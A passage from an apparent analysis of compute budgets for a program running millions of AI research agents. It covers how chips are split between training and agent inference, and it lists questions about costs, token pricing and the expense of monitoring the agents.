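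The table covers only the 100 days when all three uses overlap, though it would apply all year if the program started each training run as soon as the last one ended. Otherwise, the whole cluster could support 3 million agents and their experiments for the other 265 days. A program that alternated between training and running agents could complete the full-size run and still average about 2.2 million agents over the year. That looks like a much better use of the chips, if the program can tolerate long periods without agents or without training.

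### Questions to put to a budget

These questions should show whether a budget includes the running cost, and whether adding one would count anything twice:

- Is the figure a purchase price, an annual cost or a spending limit, and how many years does it cover? Agents have to fit inside a spending limit, but they may add to an estimate built up from separate costs.
- What will the chips do on the day after training ends? If the next training run starts immediately, the agents need chips of their own.
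- How many agents does the program expect to run, on which model, and for how many hours a year? "One million automated researchers" isn't enough to calculate a cost.
- Will agents run during training, and are there chips for the experiments they launch?
- Does the program own its model, or will it pay a company for tokens? If it pays a company, is the price closer to the API price or the serving cost?
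- How much of the inference is donated or paid for by sales to customers, and who pays if that money stops?
- Who pays for electricity, staff and repairs after the training run? Berg and Ho's 20% for costs other than hardware comes to about $49 billion a year, but only during the three years of purchases.
- Who pays to monitor the agents, and on which chips? At Dean's rate of 5% of inference, monitoring a million agents would take another 135,000 H100-equivalents.
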